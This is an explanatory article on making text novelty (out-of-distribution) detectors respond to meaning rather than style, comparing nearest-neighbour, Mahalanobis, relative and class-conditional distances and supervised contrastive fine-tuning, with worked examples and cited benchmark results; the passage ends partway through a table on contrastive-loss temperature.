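# Training text novelty detectors to respond to meaning rather than style

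## What does a text novelty detector measure, and why does style dominate it?

A text novelty detector estimates whether a new text resembles a classifier's training data. Researchers treat this as out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Text from the same source and classes as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and text from a different source or class is OOD. Classifiers need this check because they cannot answer "none of these". A model with two labels assigns one of them to every text, sometimes with high confidence even when neither fits. *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran, Baran and colleagues, 2023) describes a common arrangement in document processing, where the detector passes unusual texts to a human reviewer and the classifier handles the rest.

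Suppose a classifier sorts one news site's headlines into politics and business. It then receives a sports headline from the same site, written in the same terse style, and a tweet about a Senate vote, full of slang and hashtags. Neither label fits the sports headline, but "politics" fits the tweet. A detector that responded to meaning would flag the headline and accept the tweet. Detectors that measure distance in the embeddings of an off-the-shelf language model tend to do the opposite, partly because of how they compute distance but mostly because of what the embeddings contain.

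### From text to decision

An encoder, a neural network that turns text into numbers, converts the headline into a vector called its embedding. Many of the experiments on this subject use the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, whose base versions produce a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or word fragment). The engineer then has to reduce these to a single vector for the whole text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) use the vector of a special token at the start of the text, while others average the vectors of all tokens. The detector computes how far this embedding is from the embeddings of the training texts, and the system abstains if the distance exceeds a threshold. By convention, engineers set the threshold so that 95% of ID texts pass, which requires no examples of novel text.

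Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use a distance to individual training examples. They scale every embedding to length 1, compute the ordinary Euclidean distance from the new embedding z to each training embedding, sort the results and keep the k-th smallest:

r(z) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

With k = 10, the score of the sports headline is its distance to the tenth-closest training headline. A k above 1 keeps a single stray training text from making an odd input look familiar. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets the threshold by computing the same k-th-neighbour distance for each training item, sorting these distances, and taking the value at the chosen percentile. With 1,000 training headlines and a tolerated false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th-smallest distance.

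The Mahalanobis distance replaces the individual training texts with a summary of them. It needs their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the embeddings vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, write it as

MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

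(Strictly, the distance is the square root of this quantity, but both rank texts identically.) The score rises as z becomes less probable under a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with that mean and covariance. The formula uses no labels, so the distance is class-agnostic and treats the politics and business headlines as one group.

Dividing by variance makes the score more sensitive to directions in which the training embeddings vary little. Suppose their variance is 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another. A new text that lies 2 units from the mean scores 2²/4 = 1 if it differs in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 if it differs in the second. Headlines from a single site cover many subjects but share one house style. To the extent that subject and style occupy separate directions, a change of style therefore raises the score more than an equally large change of subject.

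A single mean also assumes that the training data form one cluster. *Rainproof* (2022) names this as the main drawback of the method, and notes that text classification reduces the problem by fitting one scorer per class. The nearest-neighbour score avoids the assumption, which is an advantage because individual classes failed a normality test that Sun and colleagues ran on their image classifier's embeddings. But both scores use the same embeddings, so if the encoder places sports headlines among the political ones, neither score can separate them.

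### AUROC and FPR95

AUROC, one of two measures that recur in the experiments, is the probability that a random OOD text gets a higher novelty score than a random ID text. Suppose an evaluator scores 20 ordinary (ID) headlines and 10 sports (OOD) headlines, which make 200 pairs of one ordinary and one sports headline. If the sports headline has the higher score in 160 of those pairs, the AUROC is 80%. Random scores would give 50% on average, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score OOD texts as less novel than ID texts.

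FPR95 measures performance at a single threshold. The evaluator sets the threshold so that 19 of the 20 ordinary headlines pass, then counts how many sports headlines also pass. If 7 of the 10 do, the FPR95 is 70%, and lower is better. The same detector can have an AUROC of 80% and still miss most of the novel texts at this threshold. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity FAR95, but *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) uses FAR95 for the share of ID texts that a detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD texts.

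Baran and colleagues ran an experiment close to the headline example. They trained a RoBERTa classifier on seven classes of HuffPost headlines, then tested eight detection methods on headlines from ten other classes and on tweets about broadly similar topics. The nearest-neighbour score had the highest AUROC of the eight on both. On the new classes, its AUROC was 80.1% and its FPR95 was 73.9%, so nearly three quarters of those headlines passed as familiar at the usual threshold. On the tweets, its AUROC was 92.9% and its FPR95 was 34.4%, so only about a third passed. The tweets average 30 words and the headlines 10, so length may account for part of the difference. The encoder had also already been trained on class labels, which should have helped it with new classes.

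### Semantic shift and background shift

Arora and colleagues distinguish two kinds of novelty, semantic shift and background shift. They assume that any representation of a text x splits into two independent parts, semantic features φₛ(x) and background features φ_b(x). The distribution of semantic features depends on the label y, so p(φₛ | y) ≠ p(φₛ), while that of background features does not, so p(φ_b | y) = p(φ_b). A semantic shift is a change driven mainly by φₛ, as when a text belongs to a class absent from the training labels. In their example, a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. A background shift is a change driven mainly by φ_b, where the domain, source or style differs but the classes stay the same.

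The division between background and semantic features depends on the task, and "background" covers more than style. Arora and colleagues count the move from film reviews to book reviews as a background shift, because "movie" changes to "book" but the phrases that mark a favourable review stay roughly the same. The same move would be a semantic shift for a classifier that sorts texts by subject. Treating background and semantic features as independent is also a simplification, as they acknowledge. For example, business headlines probably contain more numbers than political ones, and this difference is partly a matter of class and partly a matter of style.

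Researchers build three kinds of test from these ideas:

| Test | What changes | In the headline example | Typical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-domain | The class; source and style stay nearly fixed | A sports headline from the same site | Some classes of one news dataset serve as ID, the rest as OOD |
| Background-shift | Source, style or length; the classes stay fixed | A political tweet | Short film-review sentences against full-length film reviews |
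| Cross-task | Meaning and style together | A photo caption | Film reviews against image captions |

A high score on a cross-task test is hard to interpret. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, include a test in which film-review sentences are ID and a caption such as "a trailer drives down a red brick road" is OOD. A detector could flag that caption for its subject or for its flat descriptive style and get the same score. Their other test uses a single collection of requests to a virtual assistant, where the detector must distinguish a question about sports teams from questions about bank transfers and leftover rice. Arora and colleagues exclude cross-task pairs from their study, arguing that users generally know what a system is for. Background-shift tests can be easy because the texts differ in length. Chen and colleagues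 point out that the full reviews in one popular pair average 230 tokens and the short ones 19, which is nearly enough to separate them.

### Why pre-trained encoders group text by source

A pre-trained encoder is the language model as its developers released it, before anyone trains it on the labelled headlines. BERT and RoBERTa learned through masked language modelling, in which the training program hides some words in a passage and adjusts the network to predict them better from the words on both sides. This task does not separate meaning from style. A hidden word is more likely to be slang or a hashtag if the passage is a tweet, and more likely to be "Regulation" if it is European legislation. Training strengthens any cue that improves the predictions, and the source of a passage helps predict many of the hidden words.

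Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether encoders separate domains without domain labels. They took 2,000 English sentences from each of five collections: film and television subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran, and software manuals. They averaged the token vectors in each sentence and used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the averages into five groups. They then measured purity, the percentage of sentences that came from the most common domain in their group. BERT-base reached 87.66%. GPT-2, which predicts each word only from the words before it, reached 70.30%, and word2vec, an older method with one fixed vector per word, reached 53.65%. Aharoni and Goldberg suggest that masked models such as BERT do better because they use the whole sentence.

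The five collections differ in subject as well as style, and the purity figure doesn't separate their effects. The algorithm's mistakes are more informative. Some follow subject, as when it grouped a subtitle that mentions a virus with the medical sentences. Others follow form, since 61% of the 372 sentences that it wrongly grouped with the subtitles contained a personal pronoun or a question mark, compared with 40% of sentences in the whole corpus. For example, it grouped "What is Avonex?", from a medical document, with film dialogue.

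The effect of source is clearer when the texts cover more similar subjects. Fan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, embedded summaries of bills in the US Congress alongside senators' tweets and found that clustering could produce groups dominated by one source. This is close to the example of a political headline and a political tweet. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) reviews evidence that dense text embeddings encode source and language alongside meaning, which suggests that the problem has persisted in models developed after BERT.

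Differences between classes within one source are small by comparison. Uppaal and colleagues measured angles between the RoBERTa embeddings of a news dataset before any training on its labels. The centres of the classes were about 3 degrees apart on average, while a typical text was about 9 degrees from the centre of its own class. The classes therefore overlap heavily, and unseen news classes fell in the same region when plotted. The pre-trained encoder detected texts from other domains nearly perfectly but did poorly on the unseen news classes.

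Vocabulary alone is often enough to identify a text's source. To estimate an upper bound on detection, Arora and colleagues trained a simple classifier on word counts from labelled examples of both ID and OOD text. Its AUROC was between 96.7% and 100% on twelve background-shift pairs. On unseen classes, its AUROC was 72.0% for news but 99.6% for encyclopedia entries, so a new topic can also be easy to detect when its vocabulary is distinctive. Ren and colleagues found that a new domain can be hard to detect when its vocabulary is familiar. They tested a translation model on legal text, a domain outside its training set, and the Mahalanobis distance on the model's input embeddings gave an AUROC of 51.1%, close to chance. They suggest this may be because the legal test set had the highest single-word overlap with the training data, at 48.8%.

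A distance to the whole training set adds up deviations in every feature, relevant or not. In a simulation with 40 semantic and 160 background features, Arora and colleagues compared a score based on the probability of the entire input with one based on a classifier's confidence. The confidence score generally detected semantic shift better because the classifier gives no weight to the background features, whereas their random variation partly obscures the semantic signal in the whole-input score. For the same reason, the confidence score could not detect a background shift at all.

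The three remedies change different parts of the detector. Supervised contrastive fine-tuning trains the encoder further on the labelled headlines, pulling texts with the same label together and pushing texts with different labels apart, so a sports headline may land in the gap between the known classes. A class-conditional distance compares the text with the nearest known class instead of the whole training set, so a headline that fits neither politics nor business no longer gets a low novelty score just because those two classes are far apart. Linear erasure removes the directions that reveal source or style from the embeddings, so the remaining distance depends more on meaning.

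### What should the detector reject?

Not every reaction to style is a defect. A classifier is bound to mislabel the sports headline, because neither available label is right, but it may label the tweet correctly. Arora and colleagues found that a sentiment classifier with 93.8% accuracy on short film-review sentences scored 94.4% on Yelp reviews of businesses, so a detector that rejected the Yelp reviews would have discarded good answers. They suggest that in such cases it may be better to adapt the model to the new domain than to detect it. In the same study, however, a change of domain sharply reduced accuracy on natural language inference, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. A classifier scored 90.1% on its own dataset but 67.5% on one from a different domain.

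Ren and colleagues found that a model trained to summarise BBC articles sometimes produced "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN article. The task and the broad subject, news, were the same, but the publisher had changed. They still consider total abstention too conservative for nearby sources, and propose combining the novelty score with the model's own confidence to decide which outputs to release. Chen and colleagues favour total abstention for safety-critical uses, where a wrong prediction does more harm than an unnecessary referral to a person.

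So the right target depends on how much harm an error does and how well the classifier handles unfamiliar writing. A publisher who sorts readers' posts by topic is harmed little by a wrong label and would want the political tweet let through. A hospital that sorts patients' messages might well want a person to look at anything unusual, including a familiar complaint in an unfamiliar style. A detector that ignores style would not flag that complaint, so the hospital would lose a safeguard.

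## Does measuring distance to each known class help?

Measuring the distance to each known class makes a detector more sensitive to new topics that fall between the classes, but the detector still reacts to an unfamiliar style as strongly as before. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the class-agnostic distance from the class-conditional one. This removes much of the reaction to style, but it can also remove the reaction to some new topics.

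### The formulas

For the class-conditional Mahalanobis distance, the engineer first averages the embeddings of the N_c training texts in each class c:

μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i: yᵢ = c} zᵢ

The next step is to subtract from every training embedding the mean of its own class, and to compute one covariance matrix from what remains:

Σ_w = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i: yᵢ = c} (zᵢ − μ_c)(zᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ

This matrix describes how texts vary within a class. All classes share it, because a separate matrix for each class would need far more data. For an embedding of 768 numbers, a single covariance matrix already has 295,296 distinct entries. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest class:

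MD_class(z) = min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_w⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The class-agnostic version, MD₀(z), is the Mahalanobis distance defined earlier, computed with the mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀ of the whole training set. Some papers call it the marginal Mahalanobis distance.

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, proposed the difference between the two:

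RMD(z) = MD_class(z) − MD₀(z)

This relative distance is high when a text fits every known class much worse than it fits the training set as a whole. Familiar texts often have negative scores because they fit their own class better than the whole set.

A fourth variant, the partial Mahalanobis distance, uses the fact that any Mahalanobis distance is a sum over independent directions. If l_d is the text's displacement from the mean along direction d, and λ_d is the variance in that direction, then

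MD(z) = Σ_d l_d²/λ_d

The partial distance keeps only some of these terms, usually those with the largest or the smallest variances.

### A worked example

Suppose each of the news site's headline embeddings has only two numbers, one for style and one for topic. On the style axis, political and business headlines both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. On the topic axis, political headlines have a mean of +2, business headlines have a mean of −2, and the variance within each class is 0.25. If the two classes are the same size, the total variance on the topic axis is 0.25 + 2² = 4.25, because it also includes the spread of the class means.

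A sports headline at (0, 0) has the site's usual style and a topic halfway between the two known ones. Its class-agnostic distance is 0²/1 + 0²/4.25 = 0, the lowest possible score. Its class-conditional distance is 0²/1 + 2²/0.25 = 16.

A political tweet at (4, 2) has a typical political topic but a very unusual style. Its class-agnostic distance is 4²/1 + 2²/4.25 = 16.94, and its class-conditional distance is 4²/1 + 0²/0.25 = 16. If each class follows a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of ordinary headlines have a class-conditional distance below 6, so a detector using this distance would flag both the sports headline and the tweet.

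| Text | Position (style, topic) | Class-agnostic | Class-conditional | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical political headline | (0, 2) | 0.94 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Sports headline | (0, 0) | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Political tweet | (4, 2) | 16.94 | 16 | −0.94 |

Measuring distance to the class means makes the score sensitive to topic, but it remains sensitive to style. The subtraction then removes the sensitivity to style, so the tweet gets exactly the same relative score as a typical political headline. That would suit the publisher who wants to accept political tweets, but not the hospital that wants to catch any unusual message.

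### What the subtraction cancels

The style term cancels because both classes have the same mean on that axis. Their within-class variance there therefore equals the total variance, and both distances contain the same term, 4²/1 = 16. Terms cancel this way in every direction where the class means coincide. After rescaling by the within-class covariance, K class means differ in at most K − 1 directions. The relative distance therefore depends on a single direction of the embedding for a two-class classifier, and on at most 149 directions for a classifier with 150 classes.

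This restriction affects new topics as well as new styles. Suppose the embedding has a third axis, on which both known classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A different sports headline might sit at 2 on the topic axis, like a political headline, but at 4 on the third axis. Its class-conditional distance is 16, its class-agnostic distance is 16.94, and its relative distance is −0.94, so the detector would accept it. The subtraction cannot distinguish an unfamiliar style from a new subject if that subject differs from the known classes only along axes that do not separate those classes.

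Ren, Fort and colleagues instead aimed to remove noise. They simulated two known classes in 1,024 dimensions, with means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension and no difference in the others. The novel items had means of −3 and +3 in the first dimension. A novel item at +3 is 2 units from the nearest class mean, and because the standard deviation is 0.25, this adds (2/0.25)² = 64 to its class-conditional distance. The other 1,023 dimensions add about 1,023 to every item's distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, and this variation partly hides the difference of 64. The AUROC was 83.13% for the class-conditional distance and 100% for the relative distance.

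A real image classifier showed a similar pattern. Novel images differed from familiar ones mainly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. The other directions added similar amounts to the distance for both kinds of image, and these amounts made up a large part of the total. Subtracting the class-agnostic distance reduced these contributions to nearly zero.

### Results on text and other data

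Ren, Fort and colleagues tested the relative distance on four near-OOD benchmarks, in which the novel inputs closely resemble the training data. One was CLINC150, the collection of requests to a virtual assistant that Xu and colleagues also used. Its training data cover 150 intents (things a user might want, such as a bank transfer), and its novel requests match none of them. This is close to a same-domain test, because all the requests are short instructions or questions.

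The other benchmarks used bacterial DNA sequences and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The table shows some AUROC figures with and without fine-tuning on the ID labels.

| Data | Encoder | Class-conditional | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant requests (text) | BERT, pre-trained | 75.48% | 91.98% |
| Assistant requests (text) | BERT, fine-tuned | 97.92% | 97.62% |
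| Bacterial DNA | BERT-style, pre-trained on DNA | 48.46% | 60.36% |
| Bacterial DNA | BERT-style, fine-tuned | 55.87% | 72.04% |
| CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD (images) | Vision Transformer, pre-trained | 67.19% | 79.91% |
| CIFAR-100 as ID, CIFAR-10 as OOD (images) | Vision Transformer, fine-tuned | 94.42% | 93.09% |

On text, the subtraction added 16.5 percentage points before fine-tuning and nothing after it. Ren, Fort and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning makes most of the encoder's features distinguish familiar from novel inputs, leaving less shared variation to remove. On DNA, however, the relative distance kept its advantage after fine-tuning. The class-conditional distance was also unstable on DNA. Its AUROC peaked at 77.49% early in fine-tuning, when the classifier was still relatively inaccurate, and fell to 55.87% by the end.

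These results support using the relative distance to detect new intents with a pre-trained encoder, although they come from a single text dataset. None of the four benchmarks tests a large change of style or source, so they can't show any drawback the relative distance has in those cases. Ren, Fort and colleagues mention earlier image research where the class-agnostic distance worked well on very different images, such as photographs of house numbers when the classifier knows animals and vehicles. On their harder pair, with CIFAR-100 as ID, the class-agnostic distance reached only 52.88%, close to chance.

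Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, ran a broader comparison on text. They fine-tuned several encoders to classify intents and then tested whether the models could recognise requests outside the known ones. They used three datasets:

- CLINC150 has 15,000 training requests, and its test set has 4,500 familiar requests and 1,000 novel ones.
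- ROSTD has about 30,000 training requests in 12 classes, which the researchers also merged into 3. Its novel requests are mostly subjective, vague or emotional.
- SNIPS has 7 intents. The researchers randomly divided the intents into known and novel, with about 75% of the data on the known side, and averaged over the splits.

With RoBERTa, the class-conditional distance was better on all three than the baseline, maximum softmax probability, which treats a text as novel if the classifier's highest class probability is low. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

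| Dataset | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, class-conditional | FPR95, confidence | FPR95, class-conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | 97.1% | 98.4% | 12.5% | 7.3% |
| ROSTD (12 classes) | 99.3% | 99.8% | 1.8% | 1.0% |
| SNIPS | 95.3% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 11.2% |

This table compares a distance with a confidence score, so it does not isolate the benefit of using labels in the distance formula. Podolskiy and colleagues tested this by comparing the class-conditional distance with the marginal distance and with partial versions of both. All four performed far better than Euclidean distance, which ignores the covariance, but they differed little from one another. The researchers report these results in a chart without exact figures, so some of the four may have small advantages that readers cannot measure.

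The class-conditional distance also needs enough examples of each class to estimate that class's mean. When Podolskiy and colleagues reduced the CLINC150 training data, the marginal and partial versions were more stable than the class-conditional one. Having few examples makes the covariance hard to estimate too. Five examples of each of 150 intents make 750 texts, whose deviations from the 150 class means span at most 600 directions. A 768-dimensional covariance matrix computed from those deviations has no ordinary inverse.

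*Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (Talur, Smirnov and Missault, 2026) addresses this problem with shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix. The paper compares the shrunk estimate with the standard one on several intent datasets, using five examples per intent.

Distance to the nearest class helps when a new topic falls between the known classes, but not when it falls inside one of them. Podolskiy and colleagues describe examples of the second case. CLINC150 has an intent for sending a text message, and the detector wrongly accepted "read my friend's text message", which requires a different action. It also matched a question about an actress's age to the intent for asking the assistant's own age. In the two-axis example, such an error corresponds to a new topic at (0, 2.5), whose class-conditional distance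 is only 0.5²/0.25 = 1.

### Why the labels sometimes add little

The labels may add little in a pre-trained encoder because the classes overlap, an overlap Uppaal and colleagues measured for news topics. Suppose the politics and business means move to +0.5 and −0.5 while the within-class variance rises to 4. The total variance is still 4 + 0.5² = 4.25, so the class-agnostic distance does not change. But the class-conditional distance of the sports headline at (0, 0) falls from 16 to 0.5²/4 = 0.06. The average ordinary headline scores about 1 on this axis, so the sports headline looks more familiar than most ordinary headlines.

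When the class means are close together, subtracting each class's mean barely changes the data, and Σ_w is almost the same as Σ₀, so the two formulas give similar scores. The relative distance also can't recover a difference that the encoder hasn't represented. It may still help if the classes differ slightly in many directions, because those small differences add up once its subtraction has removed the noise in the other directions. This could explain the large gain on CLINC150, whose 150 narrow intents differ in more ways than two broad news topics do.

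Fine-tuned encoders separate the classes, so overlap cannot explain why Podolskiy and colleagues found little difference between their variants. Their measurements suggest that the reason is how the embeddings are arranged. In fine-tuned RoBERTa, the means of the CLINC150 classes were nearly at right angles to one another and almost equal in length. Individual requests lay close to the mean of their class, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means two vectors point the same way). The training embeddings therefore occupied roughly as many directions as there were classes, far fewer than the embedding has dimensions.

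Novel requests differed from the training data in the remaining directions, where the training embeddings hardly vary. The variance there is low whether or not it is computed using labels, so both formulas magnify the difference. Podolskiy and colleagues did not see this pattern in RoBERTa before fine-tuning.

The relative distance cancels any direction in which the class means coincide, so it should discard much of this signal. Yet it lowered the AUROC of the fine-tuned BERT tested by Ren, Fort and colleagues by only 0.3 points on the same dataset. A likely reason is that novel requests also lie away from every class mean in the directions that separate the classes, like the sports headline at (0, 0). If so, novel requests differ from known ones in both sets of directions after fine-tuning, and each of the three distances uses at least one of these differences.

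### The relative distance without class labels

The later paper *Self-Regulated Data-Free Knowledge Amalgamation for Text Classification* (2024) uses the same definition of relative distance to estimate whether a text belongs to the domain of each of several existing classifiers. This estimate is part of a method for merging those classifiers into one.

Summarisation and translation models have no class labels, so Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) adapted the relative distance to use two datasets in place of classes. They computed a text's Mahalanobis distance to the model's training data and subtracted its distance to a large, general collection of web text. A high score therefore means that the text is unusual for the model's training domain but not especially unusual for the web.

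In the labelled version, both terms come from the same training set, so an unfamiliar style increases them equally. In the unlabelled version, the background collection contains many styles, so an unfamiliar style increases the background term less. Suppose the training texts have a variance of 1 on the style axis and the background web texts have a variance of 16, both with a mean of 0. A tweet at 4 then has a relative distance of 4²/1 − 4²/16 = 15, and the detector flags it.

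The experiments fit this account. Ren, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a summarisation model on BBC articles and tested it on other news sources and on informal writing. They also tested a translation model they had trained on a standard English–French collection. The table gives the AUROC of distances between input embeddings.

| Model | Novel text | Mahalanobis | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 65.1% | 82.8% |
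| Summarisation | Articles from 38 major news publications | 79.9% | 93.0% |
| Summarisation | Informal Reddit stories | 97.4% | 99.8% |
| Translation | Noisy Reddit comments | 66.8% | 94.3% |
| Translation | Medical text | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| Translation | Legal text | 51.1% | 38.9% |

The relative distance made the detector more sensitive to a change of source in nearly every case, whereas the two-axis example predicts that the labelled version would make it less sensitive. These results are therefore not evidence that a relative distance ignores style. The tests also used new publishers and domains rather than new classes, so they provide little evidence about new topics in a familiar style.

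Legal text is the exception, with an AUROC that fell below 50%, meaning the detector usually gave legal sentences lower novelty scores than sentences from the training domain. Subtracting the web-text distance evidently made legal sentences look even more familiar.

Ren, Luo and colleagues also split another general web collection into sentences and used it as the background for translation. The results were very similar, which suggests that the exact choice of a broad background matters little. They also trained a simple classifier to distinguish the training embeddings from the web embeddings. It detected the CNN and Daily Mail articles with an AUROC of 99.7%, well above that of the relative distance. But it gave similar scores to news from another publisher and to casual dialogue, while the relative distance scored the news between the training data and the dialogue. That gradation is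 useful for a system that should still summarise articles from similar sources.

Xu and colleagues also worked without labels. They computed a class-agnostic Mahalanobis distance at each of the 12 layers of BERT or RoBERTa, then used a standard outlier-detection algorithm to weight the 12 distances. They cite earlier evidence that lower layers capture more surface features, middle layers more syntax and upper layers more meaning. But no single layer worked well on every kind of novel text in their experiments, so using only the upper layers does not reliably make a detector respond to meaning.

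### Adjustments from image classification

Researchers have proposed further changes to these distances for image classifiers. The image results do not show how much the changes would help on text, but the formulas apply to any embedding.

The simplest change is to scale every embedding to length 1 before computing the means, the covariance and the distance, as Sun and colleagues do for the nearest-neighbour score. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8), for instance, both become (0.6, 0.8), so only their direction matters. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) found that the lengths of image embeddings varied much more, within and between classes, than a Gaussian model with a shared covariance would predict. Long embeddings tended to have high novelty scores and short ones low scores, whether or not the images were novel. Across 44 image models and five OOD datasets, normalisation lowered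 the average FPR95 of the class-conditional distance from 42.5% to 34.9%, and that of the relative distance from 41.8% to 38.9%. The relative distance was slightly better before normalisation and worse after it, so some of its advantage on images may have come from compensating for variation in length.

The gain varied widely between models. A few models whose embedding lengths were already close to the Gaussian prediction showed no gain, but in an image model trained with a supervised contrastive loss, the FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Normalisation would not by itself make a text detector ignore style. If the encoder places tweets in a different direction from headlines, dividing each embedding by its length does not change that.

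A second adjustment drops low-variance directions. In *ReMaD*, Bolluyt and Comaniciu (2026) studied image encoders without fine-tuning. They argue that a new dataset may use only a small part of what a general encoder can represent, which leaves many directions with almost no variance. Dividing by that variance magnifies noise. Their method keeps only the highest-variance directions, enough to account for 95% or 99% of the within-class variance, depending on how evenly it is spread. It gave better average results than both the full class-conditional distance and Euclidean distance in 22 of 24 comparisons.

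This advice conflicts with the text results of Podolskiy and colleagues, whose partial distance keeps the low-variance directions. The encoder probably explains the difference. After fine-tuning on intents, those directions contained the signs of novelty, while in a general encoder they may contain mostly noise. Ren, Fort and colleagues also found that high-variance directions worked better on their image benchmark. The best partial distance used the top 76 directions and had an AUROC of 79.72%. The relative distance had an AUROC of 81.08% and didn't require choosing how many directions to keep.

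Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use the distances to all the classes rather than only the nearest. A familiar image is usually close to one class and far from the rest, so its class distances vary a lot. A novel image tends to be far from all of them, so they vary less. If d_c is the squared Mahalanobis distance to class c, after normalisation, the novelty score is

score(z) = min_c d_c(z) − α · Var_c[d_c(z)]

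where α controls the weight of the variance. The two-axis example shows how this could help to separate topic from style. The typical political headline has class distances of 0 and 64, with a variance of 1,024. The sports headline has distances of 16 and 16, with a variance of 0. The political tweet has distances of 16 and 80, and its variance is again 1,024, because the unusual style adds the same 16 to both. With α = 0.01, the three scores are −10.24, 16 and 5.76. The tweet now scores well below the sports headline, although their nearest-class distances are equal. (This arithmetic leaves out the normalisation, which would change the positions.)

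The measured gains on images are small. In Kim and Yoon's tests on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, adding the variance raised the AUROC from 87.75% to 88.64% and lowered the FPR95 from 47.42% to 44.74%, averaged over three encoders. The variance alone reached an AUROC of only 59.91%, so it is useful mainly as a supplement. They also chose α with a validation set that included OOD images, which an engineer with no examples of novel text could not do. A version without α performed about equally well on the one encoder for which they report it.

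Their theory assumes compact classes whose means are equally far apart. Podolskiy and colleagues found nearly perpendicular class means in fine-tuned RoBERTa, which is close to this arrangement, so the method is plausible for fine-tuned text classifiers. It is less promising for a pre-trained encoder with overlapping classes. In the overlapping version of the example, a typical political headline has class distances of 0 and 1²/4 = 0.25. Their variance is only about 0.016, which is too small to distinguish the headline from a new topic.

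## How does contrastive training with labels work, and what gains were reported?

Contrastive training with labels changes the encoder to widen the gaps between known classes, and can leave the distance formula unchanged. Researchers have reported large gains when the novel texts came from a different kind of dataset, but most reported gains were a few percentage points when the texts came from unseen classes of the same dataset.

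### The supervised contrastive loss

Engineers usually fine-tune a classifier with cross-entropy, which for each text is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A political headline that gets a probability of 0.99 for "politics" adds only −log 0.99 ≈ 0.01 to the loss, however far it lies from other political headlines. Training therefore does little to gather the class into a compact group. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, add that cross-entropy does not push a network to learn more than it needs to tell the known classes apart. A few words such as "senator" and "shares" might be enough to separate politics from business, but neither helps to recognise a sports headline.

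The supervised contrastive loss compares texts directly with one another. The training program draws a batch of M labelled texts and treats each in turn as the anchor, the text with which it compares the others. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, write the loss as

L_SCL = −(1/M) Σᵢ (1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a∈A(i)} exp(zᵢ·zₐ/τ) ]

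- zᵢ is the anchor's embedding, scaled to length 1. The product of two such embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- P(i) contains the positives, the other texts in the batch with the anchor's label. Dividing by their number stops anchors from large classes from dominating the loss.
- A(i) contains every text in the batch except the anchor. Those with a different label are the negatives.
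- τ is the temperature, which controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between more and less similar texts.

The fraction inside the logarithm is one positive's share of the anchor's total similarity to the batch. The loss falls when the positive moves closer to the anchor or the negatives move away.

Suppose the anchor is a political headline, and the batch contains one other political headline at a cosine of 0.9 and one business headline at 0.1. At a temperature of 0.3, the anchor's loss is

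−log [ e^(0.9/0.3) / (e^(0.9/0.3) + e^(0.1/0.3)) ] = −log [ 20.09 / (20.09 + 1.40) ] = 0.067

If training moves the business headline to a cosine of −0.5, the loss falls to 0.009. Moving it further would barely lower the loss, so the push on it soon fades. The pull between the two political headlines fades too, because the push and pull are equally strong when there is one positive and one negative. Training then does little to bring the political headlines closer, although they are still 26 degrees apart.

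The same happens in a larger batch with two classes. With 15 positives at a cosine of 0.9 and 16 negatives at 0.1, the loss is 0.071 above its minimum for those positive cosines. That minimum is log 15 = 2.71 rather than zero because the 15 positives share the total. Moving the negatives to −0.5 reduces the excess to 0.010. The push lasts longer when a batch contains many classes. With one positive at 0.9 and 30 negatives at 0.1, the loss is still 1.13.

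### What the temperature changes

The loss divides every cosine by the temperature before taking the exponential, so a low temperature magnifies differences in similarity. The table uses the same anchor and positive as before. "Push" is the rate at which the loss falls as the negative's cosine falls.

| Negative's cosine | Loss at τ = 0.3 | Push at τ = 0.3 | Loss at τ = 0.1 | Push at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
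| 0.85 | 0.613 | 1.53 | 0.474 | 3.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.22 | 0.0003 | 0.003 |
| −0.5 | 0.009 | 0.03 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

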